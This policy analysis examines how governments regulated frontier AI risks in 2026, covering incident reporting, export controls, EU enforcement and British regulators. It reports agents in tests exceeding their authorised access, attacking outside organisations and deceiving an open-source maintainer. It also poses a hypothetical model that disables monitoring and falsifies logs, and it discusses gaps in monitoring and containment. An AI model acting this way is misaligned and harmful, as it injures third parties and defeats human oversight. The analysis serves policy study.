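What counts as an incident matters more than the deadlines. Suppose that during an ordinary coding test, an unreleased model switches off its monitoring software, copies its weights to an outside server and alters the logs to hide this, but nobody is hurt.

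In California, loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The developer would have to decide whether its model meets these conditions, and would then have 15 days to report it. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a similar incident.

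Under the EU's Code, a model copying its own weights out of the company counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days unless the exemption for testing applies. South Korea's Act sets no deadline. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident, but officials wrote the rules with hacking and outages in mind.

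Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and European rules by Gomez and others (2026), which found that neither set of rules has a way to count related incidents together when each is too small to report alone. Neither has a general duty to report near misses, though the Code partly makes up for this because a near miss can oblige a signatory to update its Model Report. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

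### Washington's voluntary access and export controls

In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company was able to restore them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that these actions amount to a licensing system in practice.

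That seems largely right. A developer may refuse to hand over a model that it could lawfully release. But it now knows that the government can take a model off the market, and that refusing might make this more likely. In Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, the voluntary request is at the base and the export restriction is near the top.

The federal framework differs from ordinary licensing, mostly in unwelcome ways. An applicant for a banking licence can read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not disclose how the framework works. The 2018 export control statute also exempts most decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a company with a good case may have no way to appeal.

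Officials might be justified in keeping some of the tests secret, since a published biological evaluation could help an attacker. Keeping the criteria secret is harder to justify, because outsiders then can't tell whether officials withdraw models over weapons risks, commercial interests or a political dispute with the developer.

Export controls are also poorly suited to some of the danger. They don't naturally cover Americans using a model inside the United States, where an agent could do serious damage without anyone exporting anything. They also generally exclude software and technology that a company publishes for anyone to download, even though models released this way are the hardest to recall.

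### The attempt to override state laws

The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by a vote of 99 to 1.

In December 2025 President Trump turned to an executive order. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states and asked officials to draft a law that would override state rules.

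An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs an act of Congress or a victory in court to override the Californian and New York laws. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) report in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that in mid-August 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI statute and that state law supplied many of the binding rules.

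Supporters of a single federal law reasonably argue that frontier models cross state lines and that fifty different reporting systems would be wasteful. So far there are only a few state laws, and they are similar, so they cause little duplication. The case for overriding them would be much stronger if Congress replaced them. Removing them before then would leave the public with a federal framework that officials won't describe.

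### Disclosure and safety

Critics often say that the American state laws regulate what developers say more than what they do. A company could publish an honest account of a dangerous model and then release the model without breaking either law. The bills that legislators first passed went further. California's SB 1047, for example, would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

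After vetoing that bill, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favoured transparency, incident reporting and outside scrutiny, partly because governments knew too little about frontier models to write detailed safety rules. This is a fair argument for starting with disclosure, because a state that had set its tests for biological risks in 2024 would probably be using obsolete ones now.

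Disclosure can also become a safety requirement if a company has to keep the promises it publishes. Before 2026, a developer could abandon its own risk thresholds and face little more than criticism. Under SB 53, a developer that violates its published framework can face a penalty. But the company writes the framework and can revise it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A developer under commercial pressure could therefore lawfully lower its standards. A cautious company that commits to strict standards also takes on more legal risk than one that promises little.

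The criticism applies less to the EU. Its Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them, and a signatory to the Code can't go ahead with a model whose risk it judges unacceptable. The developer still makes that judgement first, so it partly assesses its own work, which Smakman and Davies warned against. But the AI Office can examine the reasoning and order changes. Of the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

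Whether a law requires disclosure or safeguards also affects people in other countries. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement over the EU's influence abroad. One side points out that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documentation only to its European customers. The other replies that the Code's safety measures change the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market is expensive. If the second side is right, a European biological safeguard could protect people in countries with no such law, while a Californian risk report would protect them only if somebody there acts on it.

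### Who owns biological uplift and autonomy risk

The European Union's AI Office comes closest to being responsible for biological uplift. Its mandate covers biological risk, developers have to tell it about their models, and the Commission can order a model's withdrawal. The main weaknesses are that the full evidence may not arrive until the day of release or later, and that there is no record of the Commission using its strongest powers. The office is also responsible for autonomy risk once a model is on the market. Before then, its authority depends on how it and the courts interpret the exemption for testing.

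California and New York both have a mandate to address the two risks and a way to learn about them. California may learn more than the EU about models that a company uses only internally. But neither state can make a developer hold back a dangerous model, so neither owns the risks. Each state's Attorney General can punish a developer for breaking its promises, which may deter some companies.

South Korea's science ministry has a broad duty to oversee safety, and it can order a company to correct a violation. But if no model meets the decree's conditions, the ministry has nobody to supervise under these rules. It could later become responsible for both risks.

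China's Cyberspace Administration can inspect a service and suspend it, which gives it information and power that most regulators lack. Its mandate for these two dangers is much weaker, because the tests concentrate on illegal content and the measures exclude research and internal development. It could probably take responsibility for both dangers quickly by adding biological and autonomy tests to the existing assessment, at least for services that the public in China uses.

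The US Commerce Department has shown that it can make a developer withdraw a model, and national security gives it a reason to act on biological weapons. But it relies on developers to voluntarily give it access so that it can learn about the danger before release. It can choose to take responsibility for biological uplift, but it has no duty to do so. It is even less able to control autonomy risk, because an agent that escapes during a test may harm Americans before the developer exports or releases anything.

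## 2026: cyberattacks, autonomous agents and who responded

In 2026 two hypothetical dangers of frontier models became real. Models became good enough at finding software flaws to worry bank supervisors, and agents being tested attacked organisations that nobody had told them to target. British financial authorities responded to the threat to banks within weeks, under existing rules. The official response to the agents was legally much less certain, and no regulator supervised their best-known target, Hugging Face, the way the FCA supervises a bank.

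This suggests the hypothesis that a regulator quickly takes responsibility for a frontier risk when it affects firms the regulator already supervises. The events of 2026 partly support this. Supervised firms got prompt advice on defending themselves, but their supervisors gained no control over the companies that built the models.

### A warning to British banks

On 15 May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury published a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience, meaning a firm's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They judged that current models could already do cyber work better than a skilled human, much faster and at lower cost. Berchem's *A joint regulator warning* links the statement to newly released models and points readers to earlier posts on Anthropic's Mythos. The statement came less than seven weeks after Anthropic published the system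 card for Claude Mythos Preview in April.

The authorities addressed the statement to regulated firms and to financial market infrastructures, such as payment systems and clearing houses. They say boards should understand the risk well enough to set strategy, and spending should take account of old systems that suppliers no longer support. They also say firms should know what outside software runs in their networks, including open-source code, and should limit what an attacker could reach. They suggest automated defences that work at the speed of an AI-driven attack.

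The British authorities' hardest request is probably that firms rank and repair flaws faster and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate, while managing the risk from the repairs, since a rushed update can take down a working payment system. Suppose a bank can fix 100 serious flaws a month and a new model finds 1,200 in its systems. The last repair would come a year later. An attacker needs far less time, because advanced AI can write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in minutes or hours, according to the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. The bank has to decide which flaws to fix first, such as those that outsiders can reach and that expose payments.

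In a footnote, the authorities say they do not intend to introduce new expectations. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) nevertheless reads the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules on operational resilience, which are binding.

The statement contains no requests to the companies that build the models. The FCA and the Bank of England have no general power to make a developer warn banks before a release, let banks' security teams try the model first or delay the release while banks fix their systems. A bank can put terms into the contract with its own AI supplier, but they do little good if a criminal uses another company's model. Britain's scheme for critical third parties doesn't solve this either, because it deals with whether suppliers' services to finance keep running. The Treasury has more options than the two regulators because ministers can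 propose legislation, but in this statement it addressed only the banks' defences.

### Cyber agencies were already in place

Organisations outside banking also got a quick response. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations in every industry, has published guidance on frontier AI, and the financial authorities refer firms to it. The Commission produced an EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI. Presenting it, Virkkunen said a major software vulnerability can cost more than €1 million on the grey market, whereas an AI model needs only computing power to find one.

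Anthropic also offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos, Agence Europe reported. The offer was voluntary. The Commission's AI Office would not have the power to demand access to a model until August.

These responses weaken the British statement as evidence for the hypothesis. Cyberattacks were a familiar harm, and governments had specialist agencies with the staff, contacts and mandate to deal with them. Those agencies might have produced a fast response even if no bank had been at risk.

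### The agent incidents of July 2026

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and attacked three outside organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month, though its agents did not escape. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

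AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer into approving the change. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented it.

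Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. This implies that agents overstepped in nine of the 43 Mythos runs (21%) and one of the 35 GPT runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured some runs, which made the task seem impossible by legitimate means and probably pushed the agents towards other methods. But a few agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed.

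AISI reports mixed evidence on whether the agents thought they were in a fictional exercise. This makes little practical difference to the people affected, but it matters for working out how to prevent a repeat.

The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The report reasonably emphasises this quick response, but the activity went undetected for up to three days because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI is now introducing such monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

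### Who could act against whom

AISI could stop the agents quickly because they were running on its own machines. An exchange can block a faulty trading algorithm for much the same reason. AISI had no comparable power over Anthropic or OpenAI, and it is working with both companies, by agreement, on the investigation.

AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, and contacted other affected parties. It also intends to have METR conduct an independent review, though the two were still settling its scope when AISI published its report. Many organisations would not do this much voluntarily. After a British air accident, a separate statutory body investigates whether or not the airline agrees, but no equivalent body exists for AI evaluations that go wrong.

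Criminal law is also poorly suited to these cases. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, hacking is an offence only if the person responsible knows that the access is unauthorised. A researcher who starts a test without expecting the agent to leave its target probably lacks that knowledge, and nobody can prosecute the agent because it is not a person. The victims could try to sue for negligence and might win compensation, but that would not stop further tests.

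The European Commission had more direct power. In late August, within weeks of the incidents, it first used its new right to demand information from developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Virkkunen said the Commission had questioned leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name them. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act.

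On 9 October the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies under scrutiny. Both had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the Office's questions covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

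Stanciuc places the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, so the August requests may have been a separate, broader round. The Commission had not opened a formal case by early December. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

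If the cases open in December, about five months will have passed since the incidents. That is slow compared with the technology, since Anthropic was already selling a successor to Mythos 5 by September, though not for a regulator building a case that could end in a fine of 3% of turnover. Staffing may be part of the problem. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

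### Does the EU Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents both happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act's exclusion for research before release applies to them.

The simplest of the Commission's possible replies is that the Act covers testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's systems is plainly in the real world. But the Act defines such testing more narrowly, as testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check compliance. An accidental escape from a simulation hardly fits that definition.

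A better argument relies on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which includes risks from a model's development. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this reading, the poor assessment would break the law even if the escape itself is exempt. The companies could answer that the duty starts only when a model goes on sale, and a court would then have to decide when it starts.

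Whether the exclusion applies may depend largely on which model was being tested. The exclusion covers work "prior to" a release, so as worded it should not protect tests that developers run on models customers already use. But a developer might argue that a version with its filters off is a different model that it never sold. The AISI incident shows the difficulty, because Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both known models, but neither was commercially available in the configuration AISI used.

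The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. Under the Act, a systemic risk is one with a significant impact on the EU market, so an EU victim would make it easier to explain why the Commission has authority over a test in California. OpenAI's notification offers only limited support for that authority, since a company can report an incident as a precaution without conceding that it had to.

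The exclusion is reasonable because researchers should be able to try things without filing a report on each experiment, and a failed experiment that stays in the laboratory harms nobody outside it. This reasoning is much weaker for an agent that may be able to reach the internet. Removing the exclusion only for tests of such agents would do little damage to ordinary research.

Virkkunen said on 9 October that Europe's existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). That is true only if the courts accept a fairly broad reading of the Act. If they don't, the EU will have an authority that can withdraw a model from sale but has little power over the period in which the summer's incidents happened. Even a broad reading would not make AISI answerable to the Commission, because the relevant duties fall on developers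 and AISI was running models developed by others, in Britain.

### Four British regulators write to ministers

Personal AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping or making payments for consumers, brought British regulators closer to the developers. The FCA, Ofcom, the data protection regulator (ICO) and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which also enforces consumer law, work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 16 November 2026 they published a joint letter to the Chancellor, two other secretaries of state and the minister for AI. The letter updates ministers on the regulators' joint work and sets out what the regulators expect of firms that bring such agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

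Some firms had talked to the regulators early, but according to the letter, "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). The regulators have to ask for early conversations because companies generally don't need approval before launching an agent.

Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain eight days later, on 24 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* that the ICO, the CMA and the FCA each published a warning within hours. The FCA also used *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) that day to set out its expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

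The regulators had begun to address agents before the launch. Through the DRCF, they published a paper on the future of agentic AI in March and followed it on 30 October with *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), which explains how existing law applies to personal agents. The ICO had also told Meta before the launch that users must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. But this was advice. The regulators can investigate and enforce the law once an agent is in use, and in most cases the company decides when to release it.

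Finance is a partial exception, because British law makes it a crime to carry on a regulated financial activity without authorisation or an exemption. Technology companies could come under FCA regulation as their agents start to arrange borrowing, make payments or take investment decisions for people, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). An agent that explains how mortgages work probably falls outside that regulation. If it also arranges the mortgage, its developer might need permission first, and the FCA would then have power over the developer before launch.

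Banks already have this kind of relationship. In December 2025, NatWest, Lloyds and Starling told Reuters that they were working with the FCA as they prepared to trial agents for retail customers (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). A social media company has less reason to contact a regulator first, because it has no supervisor to answer to afterwards.

The four regulators have mandates covering competition, consumer protection, finance, personal data and communications, so they could deal with an agent that overspends a customer's money or leaks private messages. If an agent breaks out of its developer's test and attacks a software company, the ICO could investigate any leak of personal data, but none of the four has a general mandate to make developers contain their agents.

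### Supervised victims and supervised developers

The main responses differed in speed and in the power behind them.

| What happened | Who acted | Power used | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models became much better at finding software flaws, spring 2026 | FCA, Bank of England and Treasury | Existing resilience rules for financial firms | Less than seven weeks after the Mythos Preview system card |
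| Agents overstepped in an AISI test, 25 to 28 July | AISI | Control of its own computers | Within an hour of discovery, up to three days after the start |
| OpenAI and Anthropic agents attacked outside organisations | European Commission | Demands for information under the AI Act | First demands to developers in late August; no formal case by early December |
| Meta launched Muse in Britain, 24 November | ICO, CMA and FCA | Data protection, consumer and financial law | Joint letter eight days before; warnings within hours |

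The financial authorities issued their statement about as quickly as the Commission made its first demands for information, which came between about four and eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure in July. The Commission looks much slower if the statement is compared with its formal investigation, but that comparison is less fair because an investigation takes far more work than a statement repeating existing expectations. The Commission did not supervise the victims, but it had legal power over the developers.

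Other cases also count against the hypothesis, because authorities that are not sector regulators changed what developers did. In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten AI developers had changed their data practices (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Its authority did not depend on whether the developers' customers were banks or hospitals. The US Commerce Department used export law to take two Anthropic models off the market in June.

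The financial authorities reacted quickly, but they do not meet the test for owning the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks. They have a mandate to protect finance and good information about banks, but they cannot make an AI developer act before an attack. The lack of an owner may matter less here than for biological weapons, because a bank can repair its own software, while the public has no comparable way to protect itself from a new pathogen.

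Cyber risk and autonomy risk can also occur together. AISI's agents overstepped during a cyber exercise, and skill at finding flaws is part of what makes an uncontrolled agent dangerous. If an agent escaped from a developer's test and broke into a British bank, the bank would have to tell its supervisors, who could make it fix the weakness and could warn other banks to look for the same one. The bank would need much the same defences against a runaway agent as against a criminal, so the advice of May 2026 would still be useful.

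The FCA would find it much harder to get answers from the developer. It could ask how the agent got out and whether the company had stopped similar tests, but it would normally depend on the company's cooperation. The AI Office could demand answers if the EU AI Act covers the test. Otherwise, the next bank's safety would depend largely on the precautions the developer chose to take.

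## 2026: how far sector rules reach, and Britain's review of relying on them

In May 2026 British financial authorities could tell banks to prepare for AI-driven attacks, but they had no power over the companies that built the models. A study by Schwab and colleagues, published that August, shows how common this limit is. It covers rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including Britain, South Korea, India, Brazil and the European Union.

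### How the study counted rules

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources in each jurisdiction using the same set of terms. They found 101 relevant documents, including statutes, guidance, national strategies and bills that had not passed. From these they extracted provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating AI, prohibitions and how to detect breaches, and reporting serious incidents. A language model suggested how to classify most of the provisions, and a researcher checked each suggestion against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

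A document counted only if it defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or dealt with a risk specific to such systems. The researchers checked separately for provisions on loss of control and on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Either was enough to include a document, even if the rest of it was about AI in general. The study is therefore well suited to finding rules on biological uplift and autonomy risk outside defence and national security, which it excludes.

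When a completed search found nothing on a subject, the researchers recorded a "confirmed absence", which distinguishes a country with no rule from one that nobody had checked. South Africa, for example, had nothing on any of the four subjects after it withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026. The study reports 382 provisions and 205 absences. The number of absences is hard to interpret because twenty jurisdictions and four subjects make only 80 combinations. The researchers must have recorded many absences more than once, probably for separate documents.

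The sample isn't random, so its percentages don't apply to the world as a whole. The team wasn't fluent in Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean, so it relied on AI-assisted translation. It took its four subjects and their thresholds partly from the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them so fully.

The study's most important limit for judging sector regulation is that it leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. A bank's ordinary duty to treat customers fairly applies to its chatbot but is not among the 382 provisions. The study may also miss some sector guidance on AI. It lists no health provisions for South Korea, although the country's medical regulator issued guidelines on generative AI devices in January 2025. The guidelines may have failed the study's test for severe harm, or the search may have missed them. Either way, the study understates how much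 sector regulators do about the *use* of AI. It probably understates developers' duties much less, because few older laws cover training a model.

### How often sector rules reach the model

Of the 101 documents, 25 govern a single sector, and they contain 97 of the 382 provisions. Financial services have the most provisions, with 21. Health has only eight, all from Singapore.

Of those 97 provisions, 25 apply to providers, and only four of these call for an evaluation of the general-purpose model itself. Three are from Singapore, and the fourth is from a 2024 review of foundation models by Britain's competition authority. None of the four is enforceable. The enforceable sector provisions apply to systems already running inside an organisation the regulator supervises.

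Economy-wide documents don't do much better than sector documents. Only 85 provisions in the whole study are binding, and only two of those require the company that built a model to evaluate it. One is in the EU AI Act and the other is in South Korea's AI Basic Act, both economy-wide documents. Economy-wide documents contain 285 provisions in total. At the same rate, the 97 sector provisions would include about 0.7 such duties (97 × 2 ÷ 285), so finding none could easily be chance.

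The regulatory perimeter, the reason Schwab and colleagues give, is the better evidence. A financial supervisor would need a new mandate before it could make a model developer run laboratory trials.

Only one of the study's 127 prohibitions concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Ninety forbid a particular use of AI, 24 restrict what a system can do, and 13 forbid a harmful result. None specifies a capability level at which it takes effect, so a developer couldn't use any of them to tell whether its model was too dangerous to release.

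Using AI to build a biological weapon can still be a crime under older laws such as Britain's Biological Weapons Act, which falls outside the study because it isn't about AI. The missing rules would apply to the model before anyone misuses it.

Governments have written a little more about assessing the risk. Eleven provisions on risk assessment mention these weapons, and five of them are in EU documents that apply before a model's release. Unusually, Taiwan's 2026 framework for classifying AI risks gives sector authorities the job of classifying risks in fifteen areas, including this one. The framework is guidance, and classifying a risk does not make a developer reduce it. But it shows that a government can give sector regulators a mandate for biological uplift.

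### How a borrowed reporting duty keeps its old trigger

To work, a duty to report incidents has to specify who receives the report, what event triggers it, when it is due and what happens to an organisation that doesn't report. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents, and only three state both a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Eight use a reporting system that a government built for other problems, such as money laundering, cyberattacks or data breaches.

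South Korea has a general AI law but, as of July 2026, no channel under that law for reporting serious incidents. Its 2026 AI guidelines for the financial sector partly fill the gap. Under them, a financial company should report immediately to the supervisor, through the existing system for financial incidents, if an AI incident that could escalate into systemic risk has happened or may happen. The guidelines are voluntary and set no penalty.

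Suppose a Korean bank uses a general-purpose model as a customer assistant, and the model starts sending some payments twice. Other banks use the same model, so the fault could spread. The bank should report it even if no other bank has had a problem yet, because the guidelines cover incidents that may happen. On this point they are stricter than the EU's Code of Practice, which leaves the developer to judge whether a near miss undermines its safety case.

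Suppose an employee finds that the assistant gives accurate, detailed help with growing a dangerous virus. The service is running normally, no customer data has leaked, and nobody has made a suspicious payment. The discovery doesn't threaten the financial system, so the guidelines give the bank no clear reason to report it. The bank might switch off the assistant and tell the developer, but biosecurity authorities might never hear about the problem, even though every other product built on the model could have it too.

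Borrowing a financial supervisor's reporting system has advantages, though the supervisor would reasonably ask why it should want reports about viruses. Companies know where to send a report, and some financial rules require firms to look for common causes behind separate incidents. None of the AI rules in the study requires this.

Officials can also change what triggers a report. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to report suspicions that arise through generative AI or deepfakes, and India's cyber agency lists AI-assisted attacks among the events that firms must report within six hours. South Korea's supervisor could ask banks to report any sign that a model gives serious help with weapons, and then pass those reports on. This would take little effort and is probably worth doing, but it would catch only what bank staff happened to notice.

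Relying on sector rules would also leave nobody with a view across sectors. Every reporting duty in the study covers what the reporting organisation controls. If ten hospitals and ten banks each see a small fault in the same model, no public body has the job of connecting the twenty reports.

### What Britain's AI Security Institute can and cannot do

Britain has written a great deal about general-purpose AI without regulating the companies that develop it. Schwab and colleagues count 44 provisions in sixteen British documents, and twelve of those provisions are binding. All twelve are in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none puts a duty on providers of general-purpose models.

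The expertise on frontier models is in AISI, which grew out of a government taskforce that began work in April 2023. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes it as the world's first government-backed AI safety body. It took its present name in 2025. According to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website, AISI would work with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

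One advantage of AISI's reliance on voluntary access over the EU's system is that AISI can test a model before the company would have to send the AI Office a report on it. A company may also be more open with scientists who can't fine it.

But the company decides what to share. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI "is not a regulator". It warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

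The last of these matters most for the American developer whose model doubled novices' success in the laboratory. Suppose the developer lets AISI test the model four weeks before the British launch, and AISI concludes that the safety filters are too easy to get round. AISI can explain the problem and suggest improvements. If the developer thinks the filters are good enough, AISI can warn ministers, but ministers have no specific power to delay the launch either. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop a release they think poses an unacceptable risk.

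### The frontier law that Britain promised

The Labour Party promised to change this before it won the 2024 election. Its manifesto proposed "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the King's Speech that July made a similar commitment, according to Rough. In 2025 ministers put the bill off in favour of a broader one that would also deal with copyright. By October 2026 the government had introduced neither bill.

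Ministers instead defended the existing arrangements. In May 2026 an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough. In the exchange, which Westminster Brief reproduces, a minister replied that regulations already apply to AI "at the point of use", and cited AISI's work and new powers to bring chatbots under rules on illegal content. The reply covers how a bank or a social network uses AI, but not what a developer must do before release.

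In a House of Lords debate the following month, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer asked why the government was legislating across sectors on cybersecurity but hesitating to do so on AI safety. The question was fair, since the government evidently accepted that some digital risks are too widespread to leave to individual sectors.

Pressure grew after the summer's agent incidents. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, was due to present a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security. The government also rejected a legal power to switch off dangerous AI in an emergency, because blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government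 Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which draws on a BBC report. It did announce a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

In October, Britain went further than its public statements might suggest. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the government proposed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based. If Parliament passes the clause in that form, Britain will have a statutory way to learn about frontier models. Whether officials could use the power to look for biological uplift would depend on how closely the final text ties it to cybersecurity.

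### Two committees ask for a law

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament. On 14 September, the committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee had spent more than a year on the subject, held ten evidence sessions and received over 70 written submissions.

The committee found the law on AI "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but nobody coordinates them, so a person can be harmed and have no way to get redress. The committee also objected that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find or prevent a fault.

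Its proposed regulator would be independent of government and have its own statute. According to Woollacott, it would oversee AI companies, monitor risks, write codes of practice and impose sanctions. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*, counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers as well as deployers.

The inquiry focused on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy, so it makes a good case that sector regulation leaves gaps even in ordinary uses of AI, where it ought to work best. It is less useful on frontier risks. A regulator for these rights could spend all its time on facial recognition and automated hiring, which have identifiable victims, and never build the expertise to judge a laboratory trial. If Parliament wants the same body to deal with biological uplift, it should include that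 duty in the statute.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee looked at frontier AI directly. It opened its inquiry on 13 October with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then questioned four large AI companies, AISI and senior officials. Its chair, Liam Byrne, said the officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

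*Guardrails for growth* followed on 18 November and identified ten gaps. The table groups them by what a body would need to be responsible for a frontier risk.

| Gap in Britain's framework | What it would help an owner to have |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | A clear mandate |
| Statutory powers of access to models | Information |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Information |
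| Evidence of safety before release | Information |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Information |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Information |
| Controls on training, containment and internal use | Power over the developer before release |
| Powers to restrict or halt deployment | Power over the developer |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Power over the developer before release |
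| Liability and redress | Compensation after harm |

Half of the gaps concern information, which seems right because a power to stop a dangerous model is of little use to officials who don't know it is dangerous. Controls on training and internal use matter particularly for autonomy risk, because the agents that escaped in the summer did so during tests. The safeguards for irreversible releases concern downloadable models, which Chinese developers increasingly produce.

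The committee recommends a package of measures, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. This duty would be broader but less precise than American state disclosure laws. Developers would need to know how much testing is enough, and somebody would need the authority to tell them. The committee says decisions about acceptable risk must rest with the government, accountable to Parliament, so the definitions at the top of its list may be the hardest part to write.

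The committee approved the report only four weeks after the inquiry's first evidence session, and describes it as the first in a series. The report makes a convincing case that Britain lacks these powers. It also acknowledges that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction, which is the government's main reason for refusing to legislate alone.

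### The government's reasons for refusing

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the government's position in a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, rejecting a law that would require independent tests of frontier models (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He was concerned that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it acted alone, and said such a law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

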